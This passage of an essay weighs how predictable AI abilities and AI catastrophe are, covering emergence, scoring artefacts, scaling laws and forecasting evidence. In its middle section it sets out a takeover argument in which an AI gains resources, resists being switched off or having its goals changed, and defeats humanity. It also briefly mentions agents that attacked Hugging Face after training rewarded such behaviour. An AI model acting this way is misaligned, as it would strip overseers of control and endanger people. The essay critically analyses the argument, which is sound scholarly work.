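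States that live on oil revenue offer a partial test, because they depend less on taxing their citizens. Many are undemocratic, as Kulveit and colleagues would expect. But Norway was already a stable democracy when it found oil in 1969, and its citizens have kept control of the government and the oil revenue. They were still useful as workers, however, so Norway doesn't show whether laws and voting could protect people whose labour nobody needed.

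## Emergence and the predictability of AI abilities

Whether people's labour keeps its value depends on what AI learns to do, and when. Kolt and colleagues call specific abilities "highly unpredictable", even though models' training error falls smoothly, and they connect this unpredictability with emergence. "Emergence" has several meanings, and not all of them imply that an ability will be surprising.

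### What emergence means

*More Is Different*, by the physicist Philip Anderson (1972), is the classic account of properties that a whole has but its parts lack. Anderson accepted that all ordinary matter obeys the same basic laws, but denied that knowing those laws is enough to work out what large collections of particles will do. Physicists had every law they needed to explain superconductivity, in which some very cold metals carry current without resistance, but took another 30 years to explain it.

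During those 30 years, though, physicists could still predict from experience the temperature at which a metal would become superconducting, as people once predicted the tides. *Large Language Models and Emergence* (Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell, 2025) argues that emergence often makes prediction easier. In complexity science, they write, a system has emergent properties when a short description of the whole can replace a long description of the parts and still predict what happens. For example, an engineer can forecast how water will flow through a pipe without tracking individual molecules. Emergence in this sense doesn't require a sudden change.

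In *Weak Emergence* (1997), the philosopher Mark Bedau defined a sense of emergence that is more troublesome for forecasters. A state of a system is weakly emergent if it follows from the system's rules and starting conditions, but we can derive it only by simulating the system step by step. His example was the Game of Life, played on a grid of cells. A dead cell comes alive if exactly three of its eight neighbours are alive, and a live cell survives if two or three are.

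In Conway's Game of Life, a pattern of five live cells called the glider moves one square diagonally every four steps, so after a million steps it will have moved 250,000 squares. Another five-cell pattern, the R pentomino, spreads irregularly across the grid and leaves smaller patterns behind. Nobody knows a shortcut for working out whether it will grow forever, so people had to run it to learn that it stabilizes after 1,103 steps.

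If AI abilities are like the R pentomino, a pattern in Conway's Game of Life whose outcome is found by running the game step by step, the only way to find out what a large model can do is to train it. But the glider follows the same rules and its path is easy to predict, so a forecaster can't tell from the rules alone whether AI abilities are predictable. Developers can already estimate a large model's training error before training it by extending the curve from smaller models.

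*Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025) surveys around 100 papers, and Krakauer and colleagues note that most of them use "emergence" in AI researchers' narrower sense, to mean a sudden jump in ability as models grow. Kolt and colleagues compare such jumps to water freezing, which is an odd choice for an argument about unpredictability, because people can predict freezing once they have seen it happen. Still, someone who had only ever cooled water from 30°C to 5°C would be surprised by ice the first time, and for a dangerous ability the first time may be the one that matters.

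### Sudden abilities and all-or-nothing scoring

Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) drew attention to these jumps in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*. They called an ability emergent if larger models have it and smaller ones don't, so that nobody could have predicted it by extrapolating from the smaller models' scores. They listed dozens of examples. In three-digit addition, a version of GPT-3 with 6 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that determine a model's behaviour) got 1 percent of answers right, one with 13 billion got 8 percent, and one with 175 billion got 80 percent.

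Experts have also misjudged why a model lacked an ability. GPT-3 did no better than chance at judging whether a word had the same meaning in two sentences. Its developers suspected that the model's design was the cause and suggested a different one. Google's PaLM later beat chance with much the same design and about eight times the computing power.

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that many of the jumps came from the scoring. An addition problem earns a point only if every digit is right. If a model gets each part of an answer right with probability p, and the answer has L parts, the chance that the whole answer is right is roughly

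p^L.

Suppose a task has 20 steps and a model's accuracy on each step rises smoothly, from 80 to 90 to 98 percent, as the model grows. Its success rate on the whole task rises from 1 to 12 to 67 percent.

| Accuracy on each step | Success on a 20-step task | Task length with an even chance of success |
|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 1% | 3 steps |
| 0.90 | 12% | 7 steps |
| 0.98 | 67% | 34 steps |
| 0.99 | 82% | 69 steps |

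A forecaster who saw only the first two whole-task scores, 1 and 12 percent, might expect the next to be about 23 percent. The next score is 67 percent, which would not puzzle a forecaster who had seen the accuracy on each step.

"Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" (2023) argues that apparent jumps in AI ability can result from how tests are scored. When the researchers scored GPT-3's arithmetic by the number of wrong digits instead of the number of perfect answers, the jumps turned into steady improvement. They also gave the models more problems and found that small models that had seemed to score zero were scoring slightly above chance. In BIG-Bench, a collection of over 200 tests, more than 92 percent of the claimed jumps appeared under just two scoring rules, neither of which gives partial credit. The researchers also created a jump in image-processing networks,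 where nobody had reported one, by counting only the images whose error fell below a cutoff.

Schaeffer told Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI) that there was no evidence that "the whole is greater than the sum of its parts". That goes further than the experiments, which tested whether scores jump. An ability can develop gradually and still belong only to the whole model, as the properties Anderson described belong only to the whole crystal. The paper claims only that some of the reported jumps were not real.

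### When the whole task is what matters

According to Quanta Magazine, other scientists thought the reply didn't fully dispel the idea of emergence. One reason is that partial credit may be the wrong measure. If a criminal must complete 20 steps to make a weapon, getting only 16 right may be harmless, in which case all-or-nothing scoring describes the danger correctly. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) similarly argues that the dispute is partly about what counts as mastering a task. Although the jump from 1 to 67 percent has an ordinary cause, people facing the weapon would still experience it as sudden.

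Knowing the cause helps a forecaster only if they can predict the accuracy on each step to within a small error. A forecaster who predicts 0.96 when the true accuracy is 0.98 will expect 44 percent success on the 20-step task, when the actual rate is 67 percent. On a 100-step task, the same error leads them to expect 2 percent instead of 13 percent.

A model's success also depends on how people use it. If a user can tell when a step has failed and retry it once, with the same chance of success, a model with an accuracy of 0.80 per step gets each step right 96 percent of the time. Its success rate on the whole task then rises from 1 to 44 percent without any change to the model.

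Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) examined long tasks in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*. Their formula for the longest task a model can finish with probability s is

ln(s)/ln(p),

which gives the last column of the table when s is one half. Going from 0.98 to 0.99 looks like a tiny improvement, but it doubles the length of task.

The formula assumes that accuracy stays the same throughout a task and that the model never corrects a mistake. The researchers tested the first assumption with a very easy task, giving models a list of words, each paired with a number, and asking them to look up one word at a time and keep a running total. The best model was nearly perfect on the first step. At a constant 99 percent accuracy, it would have had a 50 percent chance of completing 69 steps without a mistake, but its chance of success fell below 50 percent within 15 steps. Seeing its own earlier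 mistakes made it more likely to make new ones. When the researchers planted wrong totals in the record, accuracy fell further.

Models that reason before answering did not have this problem. One version of GPT-5 completed more than 2,100 steps in a single reply, compared with 432 for its nearest competitor. A forecaster who relied on the formula would therefore have been much too optimistic about models that answer without reasoning first, and the correction for that error would have been wrong for the reasoning models that followed.

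### Later attempts to predict specific abilities

Some jumps in ability also remain when the scoring method changes. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) tested models on two broad exams during training. Scores rose sharply once the training error fell below a certain level, even under measures that give partial credit. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) reports that several continuous measures of small models changed abruptly together, which is hard to attribute to a single scoring rule.

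Schaeffer and Koyejo reached a less reassuring conclusion with a larger group in *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (Schaeffer, Schoelkopf et al., 2024), which studied five families of models on twelve multiple-choice tests. The probability that a model gives to the right answer generally rises predictably with computing power, but the score also depends on the probabilities of the wrong answers, which are harder to predict.

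Suppose a small model gives the right answer a probability of 10 percent and the most likely wrong answer 5 percent, so it gets the question right. A larger model might give the right answer 20 percent and the wrong one 25 percent. It then gets the question wrong, even though it gives the right answer a higher probability than the small model did. On one science exam, the probability of the right answer was strongly correlated with computing power for about 90 percent of questions. Once that probability was compared with those of the other answer choices, the correlation was strong for only about 40 percent of questions, and giving partial credit did not restore it.

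Luck in training adds more uncertainty. A developer starts training from random numbers, and Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) found in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* that different random starts could produce either a smooth improvement or a sudden one. As models grow, the chance of acquiring an ability may rise smoothly, say from 10 percent to 50 to 90. A company that trains one model of each size will see the ability appear suddenly at some size, and a rival that trains the same models from different random starts may see it appear at another. A good forecast is therefore a probability, and more data from smaller models can't make it a certainty.

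*Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study and found that only 18 of them, or 39 percent, improved smoothly and predictably. Small changes to an experiment could also change the pattern. Scores on one test of common sense improved smoothly in one study but rose and fell in another, which gave the models fewer answers to choose from.

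This is the best evidence for Kolt and colleagues' claim about specific abilities, but it isn't mainly evidence of sudden leaps. Breakthroughs were only one of five irregular patterns. On other tasks, scores got worse with scale, rose and fell, showed no trend or were too noisy to interpret. The models were far smaller than today's leading ones, and Lourie and colleagues acknowledge that better methods may overcome the difficulty. Nobody seems to have managed this yet. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) still describes reliable prediction of this kind as a challenge, and *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) treats the suddenness of new abilities as disputed.

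### Steady averages and falling tests

Combining many tests gives a much steadier picture. Suppose 100 abilities will each arrive at a random time in the next 100 months, independently of one another. Nobody can say when any particular one will come, but a forecaster can be about 95 percent sure that between 40 and 60 will have arrived after 50 months. (If one discovery brought 30 of them at once, the total would jump too.)

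Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, combines the results of many tests into its Epoch Capabilities Index. According to its pages *AI capabilities progress has sped up* and *GPT-6 Astra*, the best score was 142 in December 2024, 150 in August 2025 and 167 in September 2026. From data up to December 2025, Epoch estimated that the best score was rising by about 15 points a year. Extending that rate from August 2025 gives 166 for September 2026, which is one point too low. The estimate used some data from after August, so this comparison makes the method look slightly more accurate than it is. A straight line through the first two scores gives 163, which is four points too low.

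Even an average can start to rise faster. Epoch found that the index had risen about 90 percent faster after April 2024 than before, so a forecaster who kept using the old rate would have fallen about 7 points further behind each year. The choice of rate matters even more for METR's measure, the length of task that a model can complete half the time. Sinha and colleagues cite METR's earlier finding that this length doubled every seven months. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1*, published in January 2026, put the doubling time since 2024 at 89 days. Over two years, the first rate multiplies the length by about 11 and the second by almost 300.

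Results on individual tests have surprised people more. In November 2024, Epoch introduced FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems that the mathematician Terence Tao predicted would "resist AIs for several years at least". Earlier models had solved 2 percent of the problems, but OpenAI soon announced that its o3 model had solved over 25 percent. Kolt and colleagues cite this as an example of unpredictability. At that stage, the result was weak evidence against Tao's prediction, because the problems varied in difficulty and most were still unsolved.

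Later results were stronger evidence. In July 2025, Epoch added a harder tier, Tier 4, and the best model solved about 5 percent of its 50 problems. In September 2026, the technology site QbitAI reported in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* that GPT-6 Astra had scored 97.6 percent on Tier 4. The model then solved the only Tier 4 problem that no AI had solved before, and Epoch declared the tier saturated, meaning that it had become so easy that it no longer distinguished the best models from one another. Epoch had corrected many faulty problems in June and cut the tier to 43, so the two scores aren't strictly comparable, but the corrections are unlikely to explain most of the rise. Less than two years after Tao's prediction, AI had solved problems harder than the ones he had in mind.

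The general index did not leap during those 14 months, but scores on a single test can rise quickly without such a leap. Suppose a model solves a problem once its index score passes the problem's difficulty, and the index rises 15 points a year. If the difficulties of a test's problems are spread evenly between 151 and 166, scores will go from zero to 100% in one year. If the difficulties are spread evenly between 130 and 190, it will take four years. Scores on a test made up only of extremely hard problems can therefore stay near zero for a long time and then rise quickly, while the general trend stays the same.

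A forecaster who knew where Tier 4 lay on the index could have predicted much of this. *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (2025) supports this approach. It compares six forecasting methods on 38 existing models, and the best one first predicted a general ability score from a model's release date, then used that score to predict the result on a particular test. But a forecaster can place a test on the general scale only after some models have begun to pass it. Before that, people have to judge by how hard the problems are for humans, and Tao, one of the best mathematicians alive, was probably as good a judge of that as anyone.

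### Thresholds for dangerous abilities

A government worried about biological weapons wants to know when an AI system will first be able to guide an untrained person through making one. A general index of AI abilities doesn't show this. If the index is a plain average of 40 test scores, a rise from 0 to 80 percent on the test of this ability raises the index by only 2 points.

The index can still help to estimate the date. Suppose forecasters know that the index will rise by exactly 15 points a year, but can predict the score at which the dangerous ability will appear only to within 10 points. The ability could then arrive up to eight months earlier or later than they expect. That forecast is useful for planning safeguards over several years, but poor for a company deciding whether to release its next model.

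Testing the steps of a task separately can give more warning of a dangerous ability. A model with an accuracy of 0.80 on each of 20 steps will probably fail all of 50 attempts at the whole task, so a tester who tries only the whole task may conclude that the model has no dangerous ability, when testing each step would show that it is fairly close. This works only for a danger whose steps someone has already listed.

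An average over the steps can mislead as well. Suppose a model has an accuracy of 0.99 on 19 of the 20 steps but only 0.05 on the last one. Its average accuracy is 94 percent, which would give a 31 percent chance of success if every step were equally hard. The true chance is 4 percent, because the model fails the last step on nearly every attempt. If the next model's accuracy on that step is 0.90, the chance of success jumps to 74 percent, while the average accuracy rises only to 99 percent. Testers who want early warning of such a jump need to find the hardest step and measure it separately.

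## What stays predictable in a complex system

A forecaster can be confident about some features of a complex system while knowing little about others. For example, AI's average progress across tests has been steadier than its progress on any single test. The case against simple forecasts holds only if catastrophe depends on unpredictable details. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares think it does not. In their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), they argue that it is easy to predict that a superintelligent AI, one that far surpasses people at nearly every mental task, would defeat humanity, even though nobody can say how.

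### Easy calls and hard calls

Yudkowsky and Soares call a prediction hard if it depends on the details, and easy if almost any set of details would give the same answer. lincolnquirk's *Is It Cringe To Believe AI Will Kill Us All?*, a review of their book, quotes their main examples. An ice cube in a glass of hot water will melt, even though nobody can work out where each molecule will go. Similarly, you can predict that you won't win a lottery without knowing which numbers you will pick or which will come up.

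A physical law justifies the prediction about the ice. Suppose a 20-gram ice cube at 0°C goes into 200 grams of water at 80°C. Melting it takes about 6,700 joules, which the water can supply by cooling 8 degrees. If no heat escapes, the glass settles at about 65°C. The same law implies exceptions. With only 10 grams of hot water, the water would cool to 0°C with half the ice still frozen.

The lottery prediction relies on counting the 13,983,816 ways to choose six numbers from 49. A ticket has about a 1 in 14 million chance of winning, but only because the machine is equally likely to draw any combination. Other lottery outcomes are still hard to predict, such as whether anyone will win when people buy 14 million tickets with random numbers. The chance that at least one of those tickets wins is 63 percent.

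Other easy calls in the book are based on neither a law nor a count. Yudkowsky and Soares are sure that the chess program Stockfish would beat you, and their best evidence is its record against strong players. They accept that easy calls sometimes fail. In 1972 the flight attendant Vesna Vulović survived when her plane broke up at about 10,000 metres, though the other 27 people on board died.

### Weather and climate

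In 1961 the meteorologist Edward Lorenz restarted a computer weather simulation from numbers he had rounded to three decimal places instead of six. The new run soon looked nothing like the old one. Suppose an error in temperature doubles every two days, and a forecast is useless once the error reaches 5 degrees. An initial error of 0.1 degrees takes about 11 days to grow that large, and measuring ten times more accurately extends the forecast by only about a week.

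Lorenz later argued that even perfect instruments might not help much, because errors in the smallest features of the weather grow fastest. If the first improvement in measurement extends the forecast by eight days, and each later one adds half as many days as the one before, the total gain will never exceed 16 days. Meteorologists still put the limit for daily forecasts at about two weeks.

Anyone can predict that New York will be warmer next July than next January, because the Earth's tilt makes summer warmer than winter regardless of the weather in between. Scientists can also forecast the average temperature decades ahead, because hot and cool days mostly cancel out and the average depends on how much heat the Earth gains and loses.

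These forecasts, however, are conditional on greenhouse gas emissions. Climate scientists publish a separate forecast for each possible emissions path, because emissions depend on political decisions, which don't cancel out as hot and cool days do. The future of AI also depends on decisions by a few companies and governments. And humanity can go extinct only once, so there is no average to predict. Yudkowsky and Soares need a case more like the ice cube, where nearly every path leads to the same outcome.

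### Whether most paths end in catastrophe

The probability of catastrophe is the sum, over every path the future could take, of

P(path) × P(catastrophe | path).

Suppose the world could take any of a thousand equally likely paths. If catastrophe has a 95 percent chance on each of them, its overall probability is 95 percent, even if nobody can predict the path. If it has a 95 percent chance on half of them and 5 percent on the rest, the overall probability is 50 percent, and a forecaster can do better only by finding out which half the world's path is in.

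The book includes a story in which an AI kills everyone. Its online supplement, *Resources for Part II*, says the story isn't a prediction, because a few plausible choices are enough to make any particular path very unlikely. But Yudkowsky and Soares think the other paths end just as badly.

1. Developers train AI systems without designing their goals, so a system will end up wanting something its developers did not intend. Evolution shaped human tastes around the foods our ancestors could get, and people came to love ice cream, which no observer could have predicted. What an AI will want is equally hard to predict, but an exact match with human wishes would be a remarkable coincidence.
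2. Whatever the AI wants, it can get more of it with more resources, and less if people switch it off or change its goals. So it has a reason to gain resources and resist interference.
3. A superintelligence could win the resulting conflict. It would have many possible methods and need only one to work, and people might understand its weapons no better than the Aztecs understood guns.
4. An Earth that the AI had rebuilt for its own purposes would have no room for people.

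The second step is the main reason the paths converge, and Carlsmith's chain relies on a version of it. It is also why the argument doesn't depend on which AI, company or weapon is involved.

lincolnquirk accepts that AI will eventually far exceed human minds and that it could then defeat humanity, but is less persuaded that it would certainly choose to, or that it would refuse to serve its creators. The doubt is reasonable, because no law tells us what a trained AI will want, and there is no useful count either. Most conceivable goals may leave no room for people, but training doesn't pick a goal at random. segyges, in *counting arguments and ai*, points out that similar reasoning would seem to rule out programs that plainly work, such as the autocorrect on a phone. There are about 12 million possible strings of five letters, nearly as many as there are combinations in the lottery, yet autocorrect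 often finds the right word.

Yudkowsky and Soares could reply that developers can reward only the behaviour they see. Many goals would lead an AI to behave well during training and badly later, and training may not favour the intended goal over these. The agents that attacked Hugging Face give this some support, since OpenAI found that it had accidentally rewarded similar behaviour. But this only shows that training can produce unintended goals. How often it produces *dangerous* ones depends on how training works, and we can't work that out by counting possible goals.

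The second step can also be true without leading to catastrophe. An AI that wants to finish a tax return by Friday has some reason to gain resources, but it would gain little from a second data centre and risk a lot by stealing one. Defenders of the argument can say that companies will want AI systems with ambitious, long-term goals, and that one such system might be enough to cause a catastrophe. They may be right, but then the prediction depends on what companies decide to build, and the argument was supposed to hold regardless of such details.

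Critics have similar doubts about the comparison with Stockfish. The rules of chess specify who is playing, that both players want to win, and what counts as winning. But there might be many AI systems with different aims, some of them on our side, and an AI could come to control more resources than people do without killing anyone.

*The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions* (Kraus, 2025) reviews Yudkowsky and Soares's book. Even if each of three open questions had a 90 percent chance of going their way, given the answers to the earlier ones, their conclusion would have a probability of 73 percent. That would be terrifying, but too uncertain to be an easy call.

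### Predictions along the way

People who know where something is heading can usually say something about how it will get there. An astronomer who predicts that an asteroid will hit the Earth can also say where it will be next month. Someone who expects an epidemic to grow exponentially from 1,000 cases to 2 million in five months should expect about 21,000 after two months. Critics therefore distrust a confident prediction of catastrophe that comes with few predictions about the years before it.

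There are apparent exceptions, where we can know how a process will end without knowing the path it will take. If a radioactive atom has a half-life of one minute, nobody can say when it will decay, but the chance that it will last an hour is less than one in a billion billion. Chemists can likewise predict the final products of some reactions much more easily than the short-lived compounds in between.

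But physicists trust the prediction about the atom because their theory also makes predictions about earlier stages, which they can check. If they start with a million such atoms, about half should be left after one minute and a quarter after two. Yudkowsky and Soares don't give comparable figures for the years before a catastrophe. This doesn't refute their argument, since their theory may simply make few predictions about weaker systems, but it removes a common reason for trusting confident predictions.

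Some predictions about AI need less support than others. Leonardo da Vinci could see from birds that flight was possible, and he was right to think that people might fly one day, although his designs looked nothing like an aeroplane. Similarly, human brains show that intelligence is physically possible, and there is no obvious reason why they should be the limit. It is therefore fairly safe to predict that someone will eventually build a more intelligent machine if research continues, but this gives us much less basis for predicting what the machine will do.

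The argument from convergence is a good reason to think catastrophe is much more likely than winning a lottery. But it falls far short of justifying the near-certainty that Yudkowsky and Soares claim, because the probability of catastrophe might differ greatly from one path to another.

### When leaving out a real cause helps

Critics of simple models often assume that a model which leaves out real causes must predict worse than one which includes them. Statisticians have known for a long time that this is false. If a forecaster squares each error and takes the average, the expected result is

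expected squared error = bias² + variance + noise.

Bias is again the consistent part of the error. Variance here is how much the forecasts would change if the forecaster fitted the model to a different dataset. Noise is the variation that no model could predict from the same information.

Suppose a café sells 100 cups of coffee on an average dry day, with a standard deviation of 10, and rain raises average sales by three cups. The owner knows the dry-day average well but has records of only four rainy days. If she ignores the rain, her rainy-day forecasts are three cups too low on average, so the expected squared error is 3² from the bias plus 10² from daily variation, or 109. If she uses the average of the four rainy days instead, she removes the bias, but that average has a variance of 10²/4, or 25, so the expected squared error is 25 plus 10², or 125. Her forecasts are therefore more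 accurate on average if she ignores the rain, even though it affects sales.

With 12 or more rainy days, she should take the rain into account. After 100 rainy days, the expected squared error of the fuller model falls to 101. So a cause is worth adding to a model when its effect is large compared with the error in estimating it.

Interactions make this problem much worse, because there are so many of them. *The origins of unpredictability in life outcome prediction tasks* (Lundberg, Brown-Weinstock and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a model with 1,000 variables, any two of which can interact, which has 500,500 numbers to estimate. The researchers whose work the paper examines had data on 2,121 children to learn from.

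### Predicting how children's lives turn out

Those researchers had taken part in one of the largest tests of prediction in social science. Salganik, Lundberg and colleagues (2020) describe it in *Measuring the predictability of life outcomes with a scientific mass collaboration*. They used a study that had followed thousands of American families since the birth of a child around 2000, and released 12,942 pieces of information about each of 4,242 families, collected between the child's birth and age nine.

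Participants had to predict six outcomes when the child was 15: the child's school grades and perseverance, whether the family was short of basic necessities, whether it had been evicted, and whether the child's main carer had lost a job or taken part in job training. They saw the outcomes for half the families and predicted them for the others. Valid predictions came from 160 teams, many of which used machine learning.

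The organisers scored each team on a scale where 1 is a perfect prediction and 0 is no better than predicting the average for every family. The best scores were about 0.2 for grades and hardship, and about 0.05 for the other four outcomes. A score of 0.2 means the squared error was 20 percent smaller than with guessing the average, so the typical error was only about 11 percent smaller.

For comparison, the organisers built a model with four variables. Three described the mother when the child was born (her race or ethnicity, education and marital status), and the fourth was an earlier measure of the outcome or something close to it. This model did only slightly worse than the best of the 160 entries, and better than many of them.

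The result gives little support to the idea that including more of the world's complexity makes a model much more accurate. But it doesn't show that simple models are good, because the four-variable model also predicted poorly. The teams' predictions were closer to one another than to the truth, which suggests that accuracy was limited mostly by the information in the data.

To find out what was missing, Lundberg and colleagues interviewed 40 of the families. Some children's grades had changed because of things that happened after age nine. One girl's father died, her mother became depressed, and she eventually dropped out of school. A boy at an online school spent one term working in the basement, where he often played video games. His grade average for that term was 1.75 out of 4, but the best model had predicted 3.15. The interviews did not suggest any short list of extra questions that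 would have much improved the predictions.

These details did determine what happened to individual children, as a critic of simple models would expect. But averages for groups of children can still be easy to estimate, and some outcomes may be more predictable from other kinds of data. *Large language models predict cognition and education*, a study of Britons born in 1958, found that language models could use their essays to predict their education about as well as, or better than, genetic data or expert assessments.

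### Simple and complex forecasts compared

Green and Armstrong (2015), in *Simple versus complex forecasting*, gathered every study they could find comparing the accuracy of simple and complex methods. They found 97 comparisons in 32 papers, on subjects such as sales, elections and air travel. In 81 of the comparisons, the simple method was more accurate than the complex one or about as accurate. In the 25 papers with suitable figures, the complex methods' errors were 27 percent larger on average.

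Green and Armstrong call a forecast simple if the people who use it can understand how it was made. A simple model can therefore have many variables. One of their best examples gave equal weight to all 27 variables used by nine models of American presidential elections, and its error was 48 percent smaller than the typical model's. Their results therefore favour models with few *estimated* numbers over models with few variables. Carlsmith's chain is also simple in this sense, though Green and Armstrong warn that multiplying the parts of a forecast together can multiply the errors too.

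They call their assessments crude. They judged which methods were simple themselves, and had expected simple methods to do well, though not this well. But they asked other researchers for contrary evidence and published their ratings so that readers could check them.

Later evidence is more favourable to complex methods. In the M competitions, which the forecaster Spyros Makridakis began in 1982, people predict thousands of series of figures whose later values the organisers keep secret. *The M5 Accuracy competition* (Makridakis, Spiliotis and Assimakopoulos, 2020) reports that relatively simple methods and combinations did as well as sophisticated ones in the first three competitions, but more complex methods gained an advantage in the fourth. INSEAD's *decision makers should rely on hybrid forecasting models* reports that pure machine learning still did worse than standard statistics in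 that competition, which covered 100,000 series.

In the fifth competition, teams forecast 42,840 series of Walmart sales. The best machine-learning methods had errors about 20 percent smaller than those of the best simple benchmark, though only 7.5 percent of teams beat that benchmark. The café example helps explain the change. Walmart supplied more than five years of daily sales for thousands of related products, so a complex model could learn from all of them at once, and its variance was low.

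### Whether this carries over to rare catastrophes

A forecaster of AI catastrophe has few if any past cases to learn from, so is much more like the café owner with four rainy days than like Walmart. This seems to favour simple models, although forecasters could test every model in these studies against outcomes that had happened, and none of those outcomes was close to a catastrophe for a whole society.

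Even within the studies, rare events were hard to predict. *The InterModel Vigorish (IMV) as a flexible and portable approach* reports that 6 percent of families in the challenge's training data were evicted. Someone who predicted that no family would be evicted would therefore be right about 94 percent of the time but miss every eviction. Salganik and colleagues found that the teams made large errors for families who experienced an eviction, a layoff or job training, and small errors for the others.

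According to Green and Armstrong, the forecast that nothing will change is often the hardest simple forecast to beat. Applied to human extinction, it has been right every year so far and would stay right until the year extinction happened. They think that simple methods are well suited to unusual events, but they have little evidence for this. In one study, experts who discussed similar past cases predicted the take-up of two new government programmes with up to 54 percent less error than unaided judgement. But new government programmes have far closer precedents than an AI takeover does.

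Squared error is also a poor guide when probabilities are tiny, and the method that scores best on it could be the wrong one for forecasting catastrophes. In the earlier example of three safeguards with a common cause of failure, the true chance that all three fail was about 1 in 1,000, and a model that left out the common cause gave 1 in a million. Suppose a second model includes the common cause but overestimates it, and gives 1 in 100. The second model's squared error is about 80 times the first's, even though the first understates the danger a thousandfold and the second overstates it only tenfold.

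The reason for preferring fewer estimated numbers still applies here, though less strongly. Without data, someone has to guess each number in the model, and every extra interaction adds another guess that could be badly wrong. An interaction is worth including if leaving it out would probably distort the answer more than a bad guess at its size would. The common cause in the example of the three safeguards easily meets that standard, but most of the possible interactions between a long list of causes probably would not.

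## Whether a forecast of catastrophe can be tested

Simple and complex models can be compared on how well they forecast Walmart's sales because the actual figures eventually come in. Forecasts of human extinction can't be tested this way. In September 2026 Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at the AI company Anthropic, put the chance that AI would kill everyone within a decade at more than 10 percent. Harford (2026) points out in *The problem with P(doom)* that the usual method of setting a deadline and waiting is little use when the prediction is that everyone will die.

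Even if humanity survives, we would learn little about which forecast was right. Suppose a sceptic gives humanity a 99.9 percent chance of surviving the next ten years, and someone who agrees with Hubinger gives it about 90 percent. After ten years of survival, an observer who had thought the two equally likely to be right should be only 53 percent confident in the sceptic.

### Past cases, theories and track records

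Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, argue that governments should not rely on these probabilities. In their view, a government that restricts what people may do owes those people reasons, and a forecaster can defend a probability only with past cases, a theory or a record of good judgement. They argue that all three are missing for extinction from AI. They don't object to forecasting in general, or even to giving unique events a probability.

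Forecasting from past cases requires a reference class, the set of earlier events from which a forecaster takes the probability of a new one. Car insurers, for example, use accidents among similar drivers. For AI, forecasters have tried the extinction of animal species, the Industrial Revolution and accidents with mass deaths, and the result can depend on which class they choose. Under one common rule, an event that has never happened in *n* cases has a 1/(*n* + 2) chance of happening in the next. A forecaster who counts AI as the eleventh technology as important as steam power gets an 8 percent chance of extinction, since none of the first ten caused it, while one who counts AI as the latest of a thousand inventions gets 0.1 percent.

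Philip Tetlock has defended using reference classes to forecast events that look unique. Greece leaving the euro would have been unprecedented, but it would also have belonged to the classes of failed negotiations and withdrawals from international agreements. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that unique events differ from ordinary ones only in degree, but they think AI extinction is much further from any precedent.

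A good theory can make up for a lack of past cases. Nobody has recorded an asteroid impact that ended civilisation, but scientists have observed thousands of small impacts and can extrapolate to the frequency of large ones. They can also use data from nuclear tests to estimate how big an impact would have to be to darken the sky and ruin harvests. There is no comparable theory of AI. Some researchers use comparisons with the brain to estimate how much computing power a human-level system would need, but those estimates don't show whether people would lose control of it.

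### A forecaster who never goes below 1 percent

The remaining test is the forecaster's track record, but Narayanan and Kapoor use a thought experiment to show how little a record reveals about skill at forecasting rare events. Forecasters F and G judge two different sets of events, whose true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 100 percent. F always gives the true probability. G does too, except that G says 1 percent whenever the true probability is lower.

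An evaluator could compare them by the Brier score, which is the squared error of each forecast, or by the logarithmic score, which is the logarithm of the probability given to what happened. To be 95 percent sure that F would score better, the evaluator would need about a hundred million forecasts from each with the logarithmic score, and about a trillion with the Brier score.

The evaluator needs so many forecasts because F and G differ on only 1 event in 100, and then only slightly. Averaged over all events, G's logarithmic score is worse than F's by about 0.000025, while luck makes a single score vary by about 0.3. Averaging a hundred million scores divides that variation by 10,000, to 0.00003, about the size of the gap. With the Brier score the gap is only about 0.0000003, so the evaluator needs ten thousand times as many forecasts.

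Much of the luck comes from giving F and G different events. If both judged the same events, about 100,000 would be enough under either rule, and only about 1,000 of those would help distinguish them, because their forecasts are identical on the rest. An evaluator could therefore ask only about rare events. Out of 1,000 events with true probabilities spread evenly below 1 percent, about 5 would happen, while G's forecasts imply 10. If each event had a one in a million chance, 300 questions would be enough to cast serious doubt on G, because G's forecasts would imply 3 events and almost certainly none would happen.

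So Narayanan and Kapoor go too far when they call this kind of overestimation "empirically undetectable". Their argument is stronger on the difficulty of finding suitable test questions, because an evaluator would need hundreds of rare events that are independent of one another and similar enough to extinction from AI that skill at predicting them would carry over.

They also suspect that scoring rules push estimates up. Under the logarithmic score, a forecaster who gives zero probability to something that then happens gets an infinite penalty. They think an uncertain forecaster should therefore report the high end of the range. But someone who thinks the chance is equally likely to be 0.01 percent or 2 percent maximizes their expected score by reporting the average, about 1 percent. As with the survey in *'Dissolving' AI Risk*, that average is the right probability for a single event, even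 though it is far above the lower figure.

### What follows if the numbers are unreliable

Molly Hickman, who worked at the forecasting site Metaculus, replied that people make claims about the future whether or not they use numbers, and that words such as "negligible" hide how much their estimates differ. She imagined a sceptic who puts the risk of catastrophe at one in a million and a worried person who puts it at 10 percent. In her example, an AI-enabled cyberattack then shuts down the American power grid for a day. The sceptic, who had given such an attack a 1 percent chance, raises his estimate of the risk of catastrophe to one in a thousand. The worried person, who had given the attack an 80 percent chance, raises theirs only to 10.2 percent.

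The example also shows how stating a forecast in numbers lets people find mistakes in it. A 1 percent chance of the attack, multiplied by a one in a thousand risk after it, is one in 100,000, which is already ten times the sceptic's original estimate of the whole risk. Nobody could have caught the inconsistency if the sceptic had only called the risk negligible.

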